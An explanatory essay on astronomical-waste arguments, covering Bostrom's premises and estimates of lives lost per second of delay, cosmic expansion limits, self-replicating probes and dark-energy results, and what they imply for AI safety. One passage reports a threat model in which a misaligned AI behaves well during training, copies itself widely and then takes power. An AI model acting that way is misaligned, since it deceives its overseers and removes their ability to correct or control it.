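# Cosmic resources, delay and the value of the future: what astronomical-stakes arguments imply for AI safety

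## The basic idea and the terms it uses

Astronomical waste is the value lost when cosmic resources, chiefly the energy of stars, go unused because nobody has yet settled the regions that hold them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its best-known form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He observed that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms" while an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people with lives worth living. By his most cautious estimate, each second of delay means that more than ten trillion people who could have existed never will.

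Bostrom argues that someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible should put safety before speed. Delay would lose a little of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it, so that person should care first about whether humanity ever settles the universe, and only then about when. He argues this even though, given the same aim, technical progress that brought settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity.

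### The argument in six premises

Bostrom does not number his steps, but his argument seems to need at least these:

1. A civilisation starting from Earth could one day reach a large part of the universe and put its matter and energy to use.
2. The more of those resources it uses well, the better the future, roughly in proportion, and the good lives of people who would otherwise never exist count towards the total.
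3. While settlement waits, some of the resources run down or move out of reach for good.
4. Any delay that people can now cause would cost a tiny share of the total, whereas an existential catastrophe would cost all or most of it.
5. People can now change the probability of such a catastrophe, and going more slowly is one way to lower it.
6. If Earth's civilisation fails, nobody else will make equally good use of the same resources.

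Someone who accepts all six and wants the best future on average across the possibilities should accept considerable delay in exchange for a little more safety.

The 2003 paper offers little defence of two of the premises. Bostrom argues that even the slightest effect on the probability of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its date, but he does not show that going slowly lowers the danger. A reader could agree that safety comes first and still believe that speed is safer. Bostrom mentions the possibility of other civilisations only in a footnote, where he explains that he counts the stars in our own supercluster (a vast group of galaxies) because he can be less sure that nobody else will have arrived first in a larger region.

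### Stars, swarms and probes

Stars matter to the argument because they are large, long-lived sources of energy that nobody is using. Earth catches roughly a billionth of the Sun's output, and nearly all the rest escapes into space. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors and capture most of the light. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search for such structures around other stars, quotes his description of a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits", which differs from the solid shell that popular accounts often picture. The arrangement is therefore called a Dyson swarm.

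Building a Dyson swarm would be hard. Dyson estimated that taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter and rearranging the material would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. This creates a bootstrap problem, because the builders would need a great deal of energy before the swarm could supply it. The 2008 search paper says that a partial swarm would be more practical than a complete one, and that the 800-year figure seems to ignore designs made mostly of thin solar panels or silicon chips. Critics also object that a spherical swarm would be unstable, but according to the paper each collector could steer itself, perhaps with a solar sail.

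A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star and uses the material there to build copies of itself and anything else it carries designs for. It is often called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. On arrival, the probe mines an asteroid or a small planet, builds factories and collectors, and then builds more probes, which leave for further stars. The home system therefore has to supply only the first launches. The first ship does not need living passengers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that it could carry just enough information and growth machinery to start a new civilisation when it arrives.

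Nobody has built either kind of machine. The argument assumes only that some future civilisation could build them. Writers on the subject often also assume that this civilisation would reach technological maturity, the state in which it has developed nearly every physically possible capability. The cosmic endowment of a civilisation starting from Earth is all the matter and energy it could in principle reach and use.

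### Why waiting loses anything

A civilisation that waits loses resources as well as time, because stars that shine into empty space burn fuel that nobody can recover. Physicists describe this loss in terms of entropy, which is, loosely, a measure of how far energy has spread out into forms that can do no further work.

The expansion of space puts more resources out of reach. Distant galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is stretching. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) compares this to marks on a rubber band separating as someone pulls it. Over shorter distances, gravity resists the stretching. It holds the Milky Way together with a few dozen neighbouring galaxies, in what is called the Local Group, and these will stay within reach. Everything further away is receding.

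The expansion of the universe puts places permanently out of reach only if it speeds up. If the pull of matter were slowing the expansion, a signal from one place would eventually reach any other, but when expansion accelerates, the gap between a traveller and a sufficiently distant destination grows faster than even light can close it. In 1998, two independent groups announced that the expansion is accelerating, based on observations of exploding stars in distant galaxies. *Limits and epistemological barriers to the human knowledge of the natural world* (2023) describes this discovery as a setback for the older expectation that patient observers would see ever more of the universe.

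The reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe, is the region that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could eventually reach. It is much smaller than the observable universe, because the light we see from distant galaxies left them billions of years ago, when they were far closer. It also contains fewer galaxies each year. Ord notes that all of this depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If a better model does not include accelerating expansion, the limits will have to be recalculated.

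### How the argument counts value

Bostrom's argument uses expected value. To calculate the expected value of a choice, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred people has the same expected value as saving ten for certain. Someone who always picks the option with the highest expected value will accept a small chance of success if the possible gain is large enough. In this case the possible gain is about as large as physics allows, so a small change in the chance of extinction can outweigh nearly everything else.

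On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of wellbeing in it, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist. It is therefore a loss if a good life never begins, and an empty galaxy is the loss of a great many such lives. Classical utilitarians hold this view, but Bostrom argues that his conclusion also follows for people who care about meaningful relationships, noble character or beauty, provided they do not count one person's welfare for less because many other people are also doing well, or a good for less because it lies in the future. He thinks these conditions can be relaxed somewhat, so that they need only hold for one significant part of what a person values. He also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, which he regards as a weak assumption about a civilisation able to travel between galaxies.

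The main alternative to the total view is the person-affecting view, which holds that what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Extinction would still be terrible on this view, because it would kill everyone alive, but the loss of unborn populations in other galaxies would not count. Bostrom accepts that this changes his answer, because people now alive can enjoy a settled universe only if advanced technology arrives in time to save them from old age. Speed therefore matters more than it does on the total view.

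### Existential risk and its relatives

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom introduced this definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). Existential disasters differ from others because they are permanent. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would be extremely horrible, he wrote, but humanity could eventually recover from either. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be an existential disaster even if it killed few people. It would also be an example of lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become practically impossible to change.

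Because lock-in is possible, humanity could survive and settle billions of stars yet still lose most of what the future might have held. Many writers now use "astronomical waste" to mean that kind of failure, or extinction. The *Astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that Bostrom's subtitle refers to the loss from delay. It suggests "astronomical stakes" for what humanity would lose by failing to expand or by expanding badly. The distinction matters because Bostrom's argument weighs these two losses against each other.

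Background risk is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe while people postpone a decision or a technology. If an engineered plague or a nuclear war could end civilisation in any given year, delaying a new invention by ten years means spending those years exposed to these other dangers. How much this weakens the case for waiting depends on how large the background risk is and whether the invention would reduce it.

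### Where the argument came from

The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković (2002) proposed in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* that cosmology gives people a reason to settle space early. On 1 June 2002 the editor of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, Mark Walker (2002), announced in *Practical Cosmology Symposium* that Ćirković's paper and an early version of Bostrom's were the first two papers of an online symposium. Each author thanks the other in his acknowledgements.

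Ćirković makes his point with a story about a civilisation that believes its universe has no horizon, an infinite number of galaxies and unlimited time, and so sees no reason to rush. A longer version in *Forecast for the Next Eon* adds that its people prefer to work on the quality of life, individual development and aesthetics. Then two observing projects find that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and the civilisation must start settling other galaxies early or lose the chance. Ćirković says that human astronomers are living through a milder version of the same upheaval.

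He measures a civilisation's success by its total number of observer-moments, or moments of experience, across everyone who ever lives in it. He concedes that it is highly uncertain whether intelligent communities try to maximise any such quantity. If they do, humanity may already have lost a substantial part of its potential total by being too conservative about settling space.

Bostrom started from Ćirković's estimate of the lives lost per century of delay. He thought it too generous to assume that a civilisation could put all the lost order to productive use, so he replaced the estimate with his own, based on a count of stars. They differed more deeply about risk. Ćirković held that civilisations which have not spread out are more prone to existential risks, so settling later means spending longer in danger, and he treated this as one more reason for haste. Bostrom treated the same dangers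 as the reason to put safety first. Both want the civilisation to survive, but they differ on the largely empirical question of whether early expansion protects it or the rush to expand is itself the threat.

### Why advanced AI made the question practical

In 2003, a reader could accept every premise of the argument without facing any practical decision, because nobody was close to building a Dyson swarm. Bostrom gave some weight to the possibility that people then alive would see a technological "singularity", but he used it mainly to show why the person-affecting view might favour faster technological progress.

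Progress in AI has changed that in two ways. First, it could bring the date much closer. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, unless countries and companies agree to slow down. They expect an "industrial explosion" to follow, in which AI-directed robots mine materials, build factories and assemble more robots, so that the supply of human workers no longer limits output. Such an economy would soon have reasons to expand into space, where sunlight and many materials that are scarce on Earth are far more plentiful. They think settlement of other star systems could follow soon after the first large industry in space. If this bold forecast is even roughly right, decisions about how fast to develop AI will also affect when settlement begins.

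AI could also do the settling. Machines survive long journeys better than people do, and a probe that must run a mine and a factory light years from home needs a capable mind on board. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, could plan and carry out the whole project. The danger is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how such a system might behave well during training, wait until it had copied itself widely, and then take power. They say there is no widely agreed solution to this problem.

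A misaligned superintelligence would complicate Bostrom's picture of waste. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, the starlight would go unused. An AI that displaced humanity might collect that starlight and send out probes as efficiently as any human civilisation could, but for aims that people might find worthless or terrible. Premise 1 would then hold, since a civilisation starting from Earth would have settled the universe, but whether this produced anything of value would depend on the AI's goals and on whether it had experiences that mattered.

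Another reason to hurry, unrelated to waste, is to gain a first claim. A first claim is control of a resource gained by arriving before anyone else and being able to hold it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first could keep them indefinitely. A government or company that believed this might hurry because it feared a rival would go first, even if it agreed with Bostrom that humanity as a whole should not hurry.

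## How unused stars are counted as lost lives

Bostrom uses a short calculation to estimate how many lives are lost when starlight goes unused. To avoid overestimating, he counts only the stars in our own supercluster, Virgo, and asks how many people they could support at once.

### The calculation

In the larger of his two estimates, computers simulate human minds in enough detail for those minds to have experiences like ours. He uses three numbers:

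- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros, or ten trillion).
- Machines built around one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

All the stars could therefore power 10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ operations per second. If each mind needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, that is enough to run 10³⁸ minds at the same time. Bostrom says that each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, which follows if a simulated life runs at ordinary speed and lasts about a hundred years.

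A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so 10³⁸ lives per century is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ per second. Bostrom rounds this up to the next power of ten, "about 10²⁹". The difference hardly matters at this scale, but he later says that settling the supercluster one second earlier would add "more than" 10²⁹ lives, which is more than his inputs support.

His other estimate counts only biological humans. It assumes that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ of them, somewhat more than Earth's present population. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at once. Dividing that by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10¹³ lives per second, which he reports as over 10¹³. The usually quoted "ten trillion" comes from this estimate.

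### How much rests on guesswork

Only the star count rests on anything like observation, and it is a rough approximation. The figure of 10⁴² comes from an unpublished manuscript by R. J. Bradbury on planet-sized computers. It depends on advanced molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, which nobody has. The brain estimate comes from an earlier paper of Bostrom's and a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Bostrom also assumes that simulating the minds' surroundings would add little to the computing power needed.

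A more basic assumption is that simulated minds would have experiences at all. According to the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, this requires that consciousness, and whatever else matters morally about a brain, depend on how the brain's parts work together and not on what they are made of. If that is false, the simulated population has no moral value and only the biological estimate is left. That estimate rests on a figure of ten billion people per star, which Bostrom supposes without calculating what an average star system could support.

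Bostrom writes that what matters is "not the exact numbers but the fact that they are huge". His own two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, and Ćirković's earlier figure of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century was a hundred million times larger than the higher one. Even if Bostrom's estimate for biological humans were a million times too high, about thirty million lives would still be lost with each second of delay. The number of people per star also doesn't affect the comparison between delay and extinction, because it multiplies both losses equally. Better estimates of computing power would therefore do little to settle the argument. The moral premises matter much more, because rejecting one of them can reduce the loss to zero.

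### What makes an unused star a loss

A star that shines on empty planets harms nobody, so calling it a loss requires several assumptions about the people who might have lived there.

The lives that unused stars could have supported count as a loss only if they would have been worth living. Bostrom assumes they would, partly because people commonly suppose that even present lives are worthwhile. His other reason is that an advanced civilisation could provide good conditions, but the calculation depends on whether it would.

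Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers the question for hedonistic utilitarians, who care about the total of pleasure minus pain. He imagines computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and similar hardware designed to produce pain. By default he expects the two to be equally efficient, so the value of a settled galaxy depends on how much of each its owners choose to make. He is fairly hopeful, because even weak benevolence could produce more pleasure than pain. If settlement would instead produce more pain than pleasure, a hedonistic utilitarian should prefer that the stars go unused.

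Shulman's argument also raises a problem for counting in lives. He expects hardware designed purely for pleasure to matter far more to a hedonist than ordinary human or animal life. If such hardware were available, a strict hedonist would therefore not fill the supercluster with simulated people. Lives are a convenient unit for the calculation, but different utilitarians would use the energy differently.

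The argument also requires that possible people count. Writing about Ord's work, a critic in The New York Review of Books asks why we should make sacrifices for people who will not even exist unless we make them. A defender of the total view can reply that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. Most people agree that it would be bad to create 10²³ lives of constant agony, although nobody would be made worse off, and the total view applies the same reasoning to happy lives. This makes the view consistent, but people can still reject it. Someone who holds that misery gives us a reason not to create a life, but that happiness gives us no reason to create one, will see no loss in an empty galaxy.

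The argument also depends on value adding up across people. If an outcome is better only when the average person is better off, a supercluster of 10²³ people is no better than a single planet of 10¹⁰ people who are just as happy.

The last premise is that value counts almost as much when it comes later. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord explains that economists usually discount future money because money received sooner can be invested, and because later recipients will probably be richer and need it less. He argues that neither reason applies to wellbeing itself. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

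Bostrom says his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but a constant rate would have to be extremely low. The supercluster is tens of millions of light years across, so settling most of it would take more than ten million years. At a discount rate of 0.0007 per cent a year, 3 × 10²⁸ lives ten million years from now would count for less than one life today. A rate that fell towards zero over time would remove less of the value at stake, but ordinary discounting removes nearly all of it.

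### Whether other moral views lead to the same place

Bostrom claims that people who are not utilitarians should also "strongly oppose astronomical waste", as long as some significant part of what they value keeps adding up as the population grows.

The arithmetic supports him. If someone gives the welfare of additional people one millionth of the weight of everything else they care about, and everything else stops improving once there are ten billion (10¹⁰) people, then growing to 10²³ people multiplies the welfare part by 10¹³. It would then outweigh everything else by a factor of ten million.

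However, the condition is demanding, because anyone who meets it becomes practically a utilitarian at this scale, whatever else they value. Many people who realized this would probably deny that they ever met it. They might want the world to contain great art and deep friendships without thinking that ten trillion times as much would be anything like ten trillion times better.

The argument also moves from value to duty, and someone could agree that a settled supercluster would be wonderful but still deny that anyone alive today must help bring it about. Ord says that his method of comparing futures does not cover the parts of morality that do not concern value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. The critic in The New York Review of Books, like Ord, rejects discounting, but worries that giving the future its full weight would make us "moral slaves" to it. Bostrom is more cautious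 at the end of his paper, where he says that mixed views "might or might not" lead to his conclusions, depending on what else they contain. That seems right, but it is much weaker than the claim that non-utilitarians should oppose the waste too.

### Whether a late start means fewer lives

Even if someone accepts all the moral premises, the calculation gives only the rate at which a fully settled supercluster would produce lives. Whether a delay loses those lives or only postpones them depends on what ends the settlement.

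Ord analyses this with a graph of the value that humanity produces at each moment, in which the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A delay moves the rest of the curve to the right. If humanity's end date is fixed, the delay adds a period at today's level and cuts off an equally long period at the end. For a short delay, this gives:

loss from delay ≈ (value per year at the end − value per year now) × years of delay

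The present population is negligible beside 10²³ people, so the formula would give Bostrom's figure if the supercluster stayed fully settled until the end. Ord reads the 2003 paper slightly differently. On his reading, a late start delays the growth to full size but doesn't change how fast the stars burn down, so the years lost are years at peak size.

If a delay also postpones the end, however, it cuts nothing off and adds time at today's level. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, compares faster progress in this case to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. By the same reasoning, a delay adds a song. The essay lists the Sun burning out and an asteroid impact as ends with a fixed date. Faster progress would bring other ends closer,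 namely nuclear war and running out of resources too early.

For stars, the important case is when resources run out. If each star system holds a fixed store of energy and materials that its owners can use at any time, a settlement that starts a century late can also end a century later, and the same number of people will live.

Ord points out that the two pictures also imply different rates of growth. A frontier that expands at a steady speed encloses a volume that grows with the cube of time. If every settled star provides a continuing stream of value, as in Bostrom's count of lives per century, the yearly total also grows with the cube. If every star provides a fixed store, the yearly total comes only from the newly reached outer shell, which grows with the square.

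Real stars have something of both, since they hold a store of fuel but burn it whether or not anyone uses the light. According to LessWrong's entry on astronomical waste, the energy lost irrecoverably in a single year could have powered a civilisation like ours for many billions of years. A later end date cannot bring back that energy, or the galaxies that recede out of reach in the meantime. Planets, cold gas and the fuel remaining in stars are still largely available to a civilisation that arrives late. Some of the gas will not start to burn for a very long time, as *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts the last ordinary star formation trillions of years away.

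This affects the two estimates differently. If simulated minds would run on starlight as it arrives, a second of missed starlight really is a second of missed computing, and the higher figure is roughly right. (It could even be too low, since stored energy might support more computing in a colder universe.)

The biological figure is less secure, although Bostrom presents it as the more cautious one. Ten billion people living around a star would leave nearly all of its light unused, just as people on Earth do. Starting a century late would reduce the number of people who ever lived only if their descendants had to die out with the star, and they could outlast it if they could store a tiny part of the surplus. A larger population could use the surplus, but then the limit of ten billion per star would no longer hold.

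### Three losses with one name

The loss described so far comes from delay. In his abstract, Bostrom counts a loss for "every year that development of such technologies and colonization of the universe is delayed".

The loss from never settling the supercluster is separate from the loss from delay, and it also depends on how long the settlement would have lasted. If 10²³ people per century would have lived there for a billion years, extinction beforehand would prevent 10³⁰ lives. Even if late starters could never catch up, a century of delay would prevent only one ten-millionth as many.

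In 2012, Shulman used the name for this larger loss when he wrote of "the expected Astronomical Waste if humanity were rendered extinct by a sudden asteroid impact". The EA Forum's entry gives two more examples. Gwern Branwen linked to the 2003 paper when he wrote that "human extinction represents the loss of literally astronomical amounts of utility", and in 2019 Siebe Rozendal wrote that "Extinction would be an 'astronomical waste'". *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, an essay about what a total utilitarian might care about besides our own universe, uses the phrase even more broadly. It uses "the potential astronomical waste in our universe" to mean everything that people could gain by creating worthwhile lives in our universe.

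The change is understandable, since Bostrom himself concludes that preventing extinction matters most. But it can lead readers to mistake the famous number of lives per second for the loss from extinction, when it measures only the loss from delay. It can also lead someone who hears that waste is astronomical to conclude that we should hurry, when the speaker meant that we should be careful.

A civilisation can also settle every star and use the resources for things of little value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of people who build endless temples to their favoured god. No starlight goes unused in such a future, so a count of unused stars would show no loss. Bostrom's calculation leaves out this possibility because it treats every settled star as a home for people with good lives.

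The essay distinguishes this loss from existential catastrophe. Let P be the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a future after a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing, the expected value of the future is P × K, and an action can change either P or K. Very bad uses of the stars, such as a misaligned AI filling the galaxy with worthless machinery, count as existential catastrophes and lower P, while smaller failures lower K.

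In one of the essay's examples, governments consider forming a strong world government to stop terrorists from using bioweapons that could kill everyone. It would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control and loss of diversity would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future is worth 1 when humanity survives without a world government, forming one would lower the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, even though it would remove the risk that bioweapons leave the stars unused forever.

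## How much of the universe each year of delay puts out of reach

Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost per second of delay is based on the starlight of a single supercluster. Nearly all of the cosmic endowment lies beyond that supercluster, and the expansion of space puts a little more of it out of reach every year.

### Why there is a limit

The limit is easiest to see on a map that uses comoving distance, which gives each galaxy's distance as it is today and ignores later expansion, so galaxies stay put. Light appears to slow down as it crosses this map. It covers one light year of the map this year, but when space has stretched to twice its present size, it will cover only half a light year of the map each year.

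Ord says that on the standard cosmological model, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already did so, light leaving Earth now would cross about 8.7 billion light years, measured in today's distances, in the first 12 billion years, and half the previous distance in each 12 billion years after that. The total would approach 17.3 billion light years but never pass it. Space is currently expanding a little faster than this simplified calculation assumes, so Ord's full calculation puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years.

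He estimates that the region inside the limit holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. A probe that had to report back to Earth could go only half as far, because its signal would have to travel back through space that was still expanding.

Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away recede faster than light, but light sent from here today can still reach those up to 16.5 billion light years away. Expansion also carries the light along, so it can sometimes catch up with a galaxy that was at first receding faster than light.

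### What a year costs

If departure slips by a year, light loses the first year of its journey, when it would have crossed one light year of the map. The radius of the reachable universe therefore shrinks by one light year out of 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks by about three times that share:

3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion per year

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, rounds this to "about one part in five billion". Out of 20 billion galaxies, that would be four a year. His 2021 paper gives three, because his unrounded count is 17.5 billion. At the lower estimate of 10²¹ stars, the loss is about 2 × 10¹¹ stars a year, or more than six thousand a second. At the higher estimate, it is a hundred times larger.

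These numbers sound like a reason to hurry, but someone deciding whether to wait should compare them with what remains. Losing one part in five billion is like losing one pound a year from a fortune of five billion pounds. If a year of preparation improved what the civilisation achieved in each remaining galaxy by more than one part in five billion, Ord argues, the year would be well spent. The same reasoning applies to faster ships and to a safer start. He gives approximate percentages for longer delays, shown here with the number of galaxies each would cost out of 20 billion:

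| Length of delay | Share lost | Number lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 4 million |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 40 million |
| 100 million years | 2% | 400 million |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 4 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 16 billion |
| 150 billion years | Nearly 100% | All but the 55 in the Local Group |

Delay also wastes starlight, though how much this matters depends on what other energy sources the civilisation can use. Stars will turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, according to Ord, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could exploit black holes would therefore lose little from the wasted starlight. One that relied on stars like the Sun, which shine for about ten billion years, would lose only about one part in ten billion of their light each year.

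### Launching to every galaxy at once

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation in our solar system could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within range. They wanted to show that aliens from millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now, which makes it more puzzling that we see none.

Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw material into orbit, where factories turn it into mirrors and solar collectors. The collectors form a Dyson swarm that beams energy back to Mercury, so the mining speeds up as the swarm grows. They assume that half the planet is usable, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to become working collectors. Mercury would then be gone in just over 31 years, most of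 it in the last four. Half its mass would be enough to surround the Sun with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

Electromagnetic guns or lasers would then launch the probes. Because the launcher stays behind, a probe needs fuel only for braking, but that fuel still makes up most of its weight. Fuel that the rocket burns late in the braking must itself be slowed down by fuel that it burns earlier, so the required mass grows exponentially:

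launch mass ÷ payload mass = exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

Here c is the speed of light, v is the speed the probe has to lose, and u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust. The function artanh rises without limit as v approaches c. With a fission rocket, stopping a 30-gram payload from 0.5c takes a probe of about 31 tonnes, and stopping it from 0.99c would take one heavier than Jupiter.

The 30 grams cover the whole replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg based this guess partly on acorns, which weigh about a gram and can build a tree that makes more acorns. They consider three combinations of speed and engine:

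| Speed | Braking engine | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Time for the swarm to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 0.8c | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 0.99c | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times allow for losses in the collectors and launchers and for spare probes in case of collisions, with two for each galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 0.99c. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, taken as an upper limit, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years. Each replicator would then repeat the process for the stars of its new galaxy.

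Even the fastest option reaches far fewer galaxies than Ord's 20 billion, mainly because the two papers count galaxies differently. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" ones, while Ord uses a later estimate with more than twice as many galaxies in the same volume. Armstrong and Sandberg also use older measurements of the universe's expansion, which make the reachable region about a fifth smaller. Their method would give roughly six billion galaxies at the speed of light. The rest of the gap is there because their probes start below light speed and slow down on the way.

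### Why speed matters more than an early start

A coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, because the expansion of space reduces its momentum. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives the range of a probe launched once at half the speed of light as 1.24 billion parsecs (a parsec is about 3.26 light years), compared with a limit of 4.71 billion parsecs for light. That is about a quarter of the distance, so probes sent in every direction could reach only about 1.8 per cent of the volume that light could reach.

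Stopping every billion years to gather resources and accelerate again would extend the distance to 2.31 billion parsecs and the share of the volume to about 12 per cent, roughly what a single launch at 0.8c would achieve. With stops, probes travelling at 0.8c could reach roughly half the volume. The stops would require few resources, since only one probe, or enough to cover expected losses, has to leave each stopping place.

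Small differences in speed therefore affect the number of reachable galaxies far more than large differences in launch date. If a probe stops often enough to keep a steady speed, the distance it can travel is proportional to that speed, so going from 0.5c to 0.8c makes about four times as many galaxies reachable. A civilisation that spent a billion years developing the faster probe would lose about a fifth of those galaxies to the delay, but would still reach more than three times as many as if it had left at once at 0.5c.

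### When to wait for a faster ship

Suppose one ship could leave now at speed v₁, and a faster ship with speed v₂ will be ready after a delay d. Over a distance L, the first ship takes L/v₁ and the second arrives after d + L/v₂. The faster ship gets there first if:

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Sandberg calculates that, for a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, a speed gain of about one billionth of the speed of light justifies a year's wait. A gain of 0.1 per cent would justify about a million years. A given gain saves more time at lower speeds. Improving a ship from 0.5c to 0.51c would save 39 million years over the same distance. The same improvement would save less than two months on a trip to a star four light years away, so waiting ten years for it would make no sense.

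The formula leaves out the expansion of space, and including it strengthens the case for waiting because a fast ship can reach galaxies that a slow one never could. The formula also assumes that research will deliver the faster ship. Physical limits must eventually stop ships from getting faster, and waiting after that gains nothing.

A civilisation can settle nearby systems while it waits to leave for distant galaxies. Sandberg argues that a civilisation with no competitors should do this first and use the energy of those systems to launch faster probes. For the long journeys, the best plan is to research for a long time and then travel as fast as possible, unless a rival might leave first.

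### If dark energy is weakening

These limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps the same density as space grows. Cosmologists describe it by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. A constant density corresponds to w = −1. To test whether w changes, they commonly use the formula:

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the scale of the universe compared with today, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ measures how it changes.

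Much of the evidence that dark energy is changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, and the apparent size of that distance at different times shows how space has expanded. According to *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), combining the maps with the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, favours changing dark energy at about 3 sigma. Adding data from supernovae (exploding stars) gives 3 to 3.5 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3-sigma result about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before claiming a discovery.

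The evidence that dark energy changes over time has weakened somewhat as researchers have revised the supernova data. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis that uses the South Pole Telescope, finds a preference for changing dark energy below 3 sigma with two of the three main supernova samples. The result also depends on combining different kinds of measurement. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds no significant preference in DESI's data alone, but a 2.8 sigma preference when it adds data from the cosmic microwave background. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) notes that these two sources disagree by 2 to 3.7 sigma under the standard model. Changing dark energy would reduce the disagreement, but an undetected error in either source could also have caused it.

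Catherine Heymans, Scotland's Astronomer Royal, said she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). DESI's analysis of its full five-year map of 47 million galaxies and quasars should come in 2027, according to Volný's Czech news report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*.

The effect of this on the limit depends on the future value of w. Ord explains that if w stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are reachable. If w rises above −1/3 permanently, a traveller could eventually reach any galaxy, although much of the matter might have decayed by then.

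The DESI results suggest that w is rising. With illustrative values of w₀ = −0.8 and wₐ = −0.6, the formula gives −1.1 when the universe was half its present size, −0.8 today and −0.2 when it is twice its present size. Such a rise would remove the limit. But researchers fit the formula to observations of the past, and it may not hold in the future.

A milder weakening would move the limit outwards, but the radius would still shrink by one light year in the coming year, because space would still have its present size. If the limit were twice as far away, about four times as many galaxies would move out of reach each year, but eight times as many would be within reach to begin with, so the share lost each year would fall by half.

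Two other possibilities would make time more pressing by giving the future a fixed end date. If w were below −1 and stayed there, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. Schilling also mentions a "remote possibility" that expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse.

### Whether the probes would work

Armstrong and Sandberg think that dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest parts of their design. At 0.99c, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. They assume that a probe could survive anything smaller and that it folds up to present only one square centimetre to the dust ahead. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is then:

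number of probes = exp(distance × area × density of dangerous grains)

For the furthest galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg's formula gives about 31 probes per galaxy, which they round up to 40. With ten times as many dangerous grains, it would give more than 700 trillion probes for each of those galaxies, and they say that even leaving the Local Group would then become problematic. Shielding might help, but they leave it out of the calculation.

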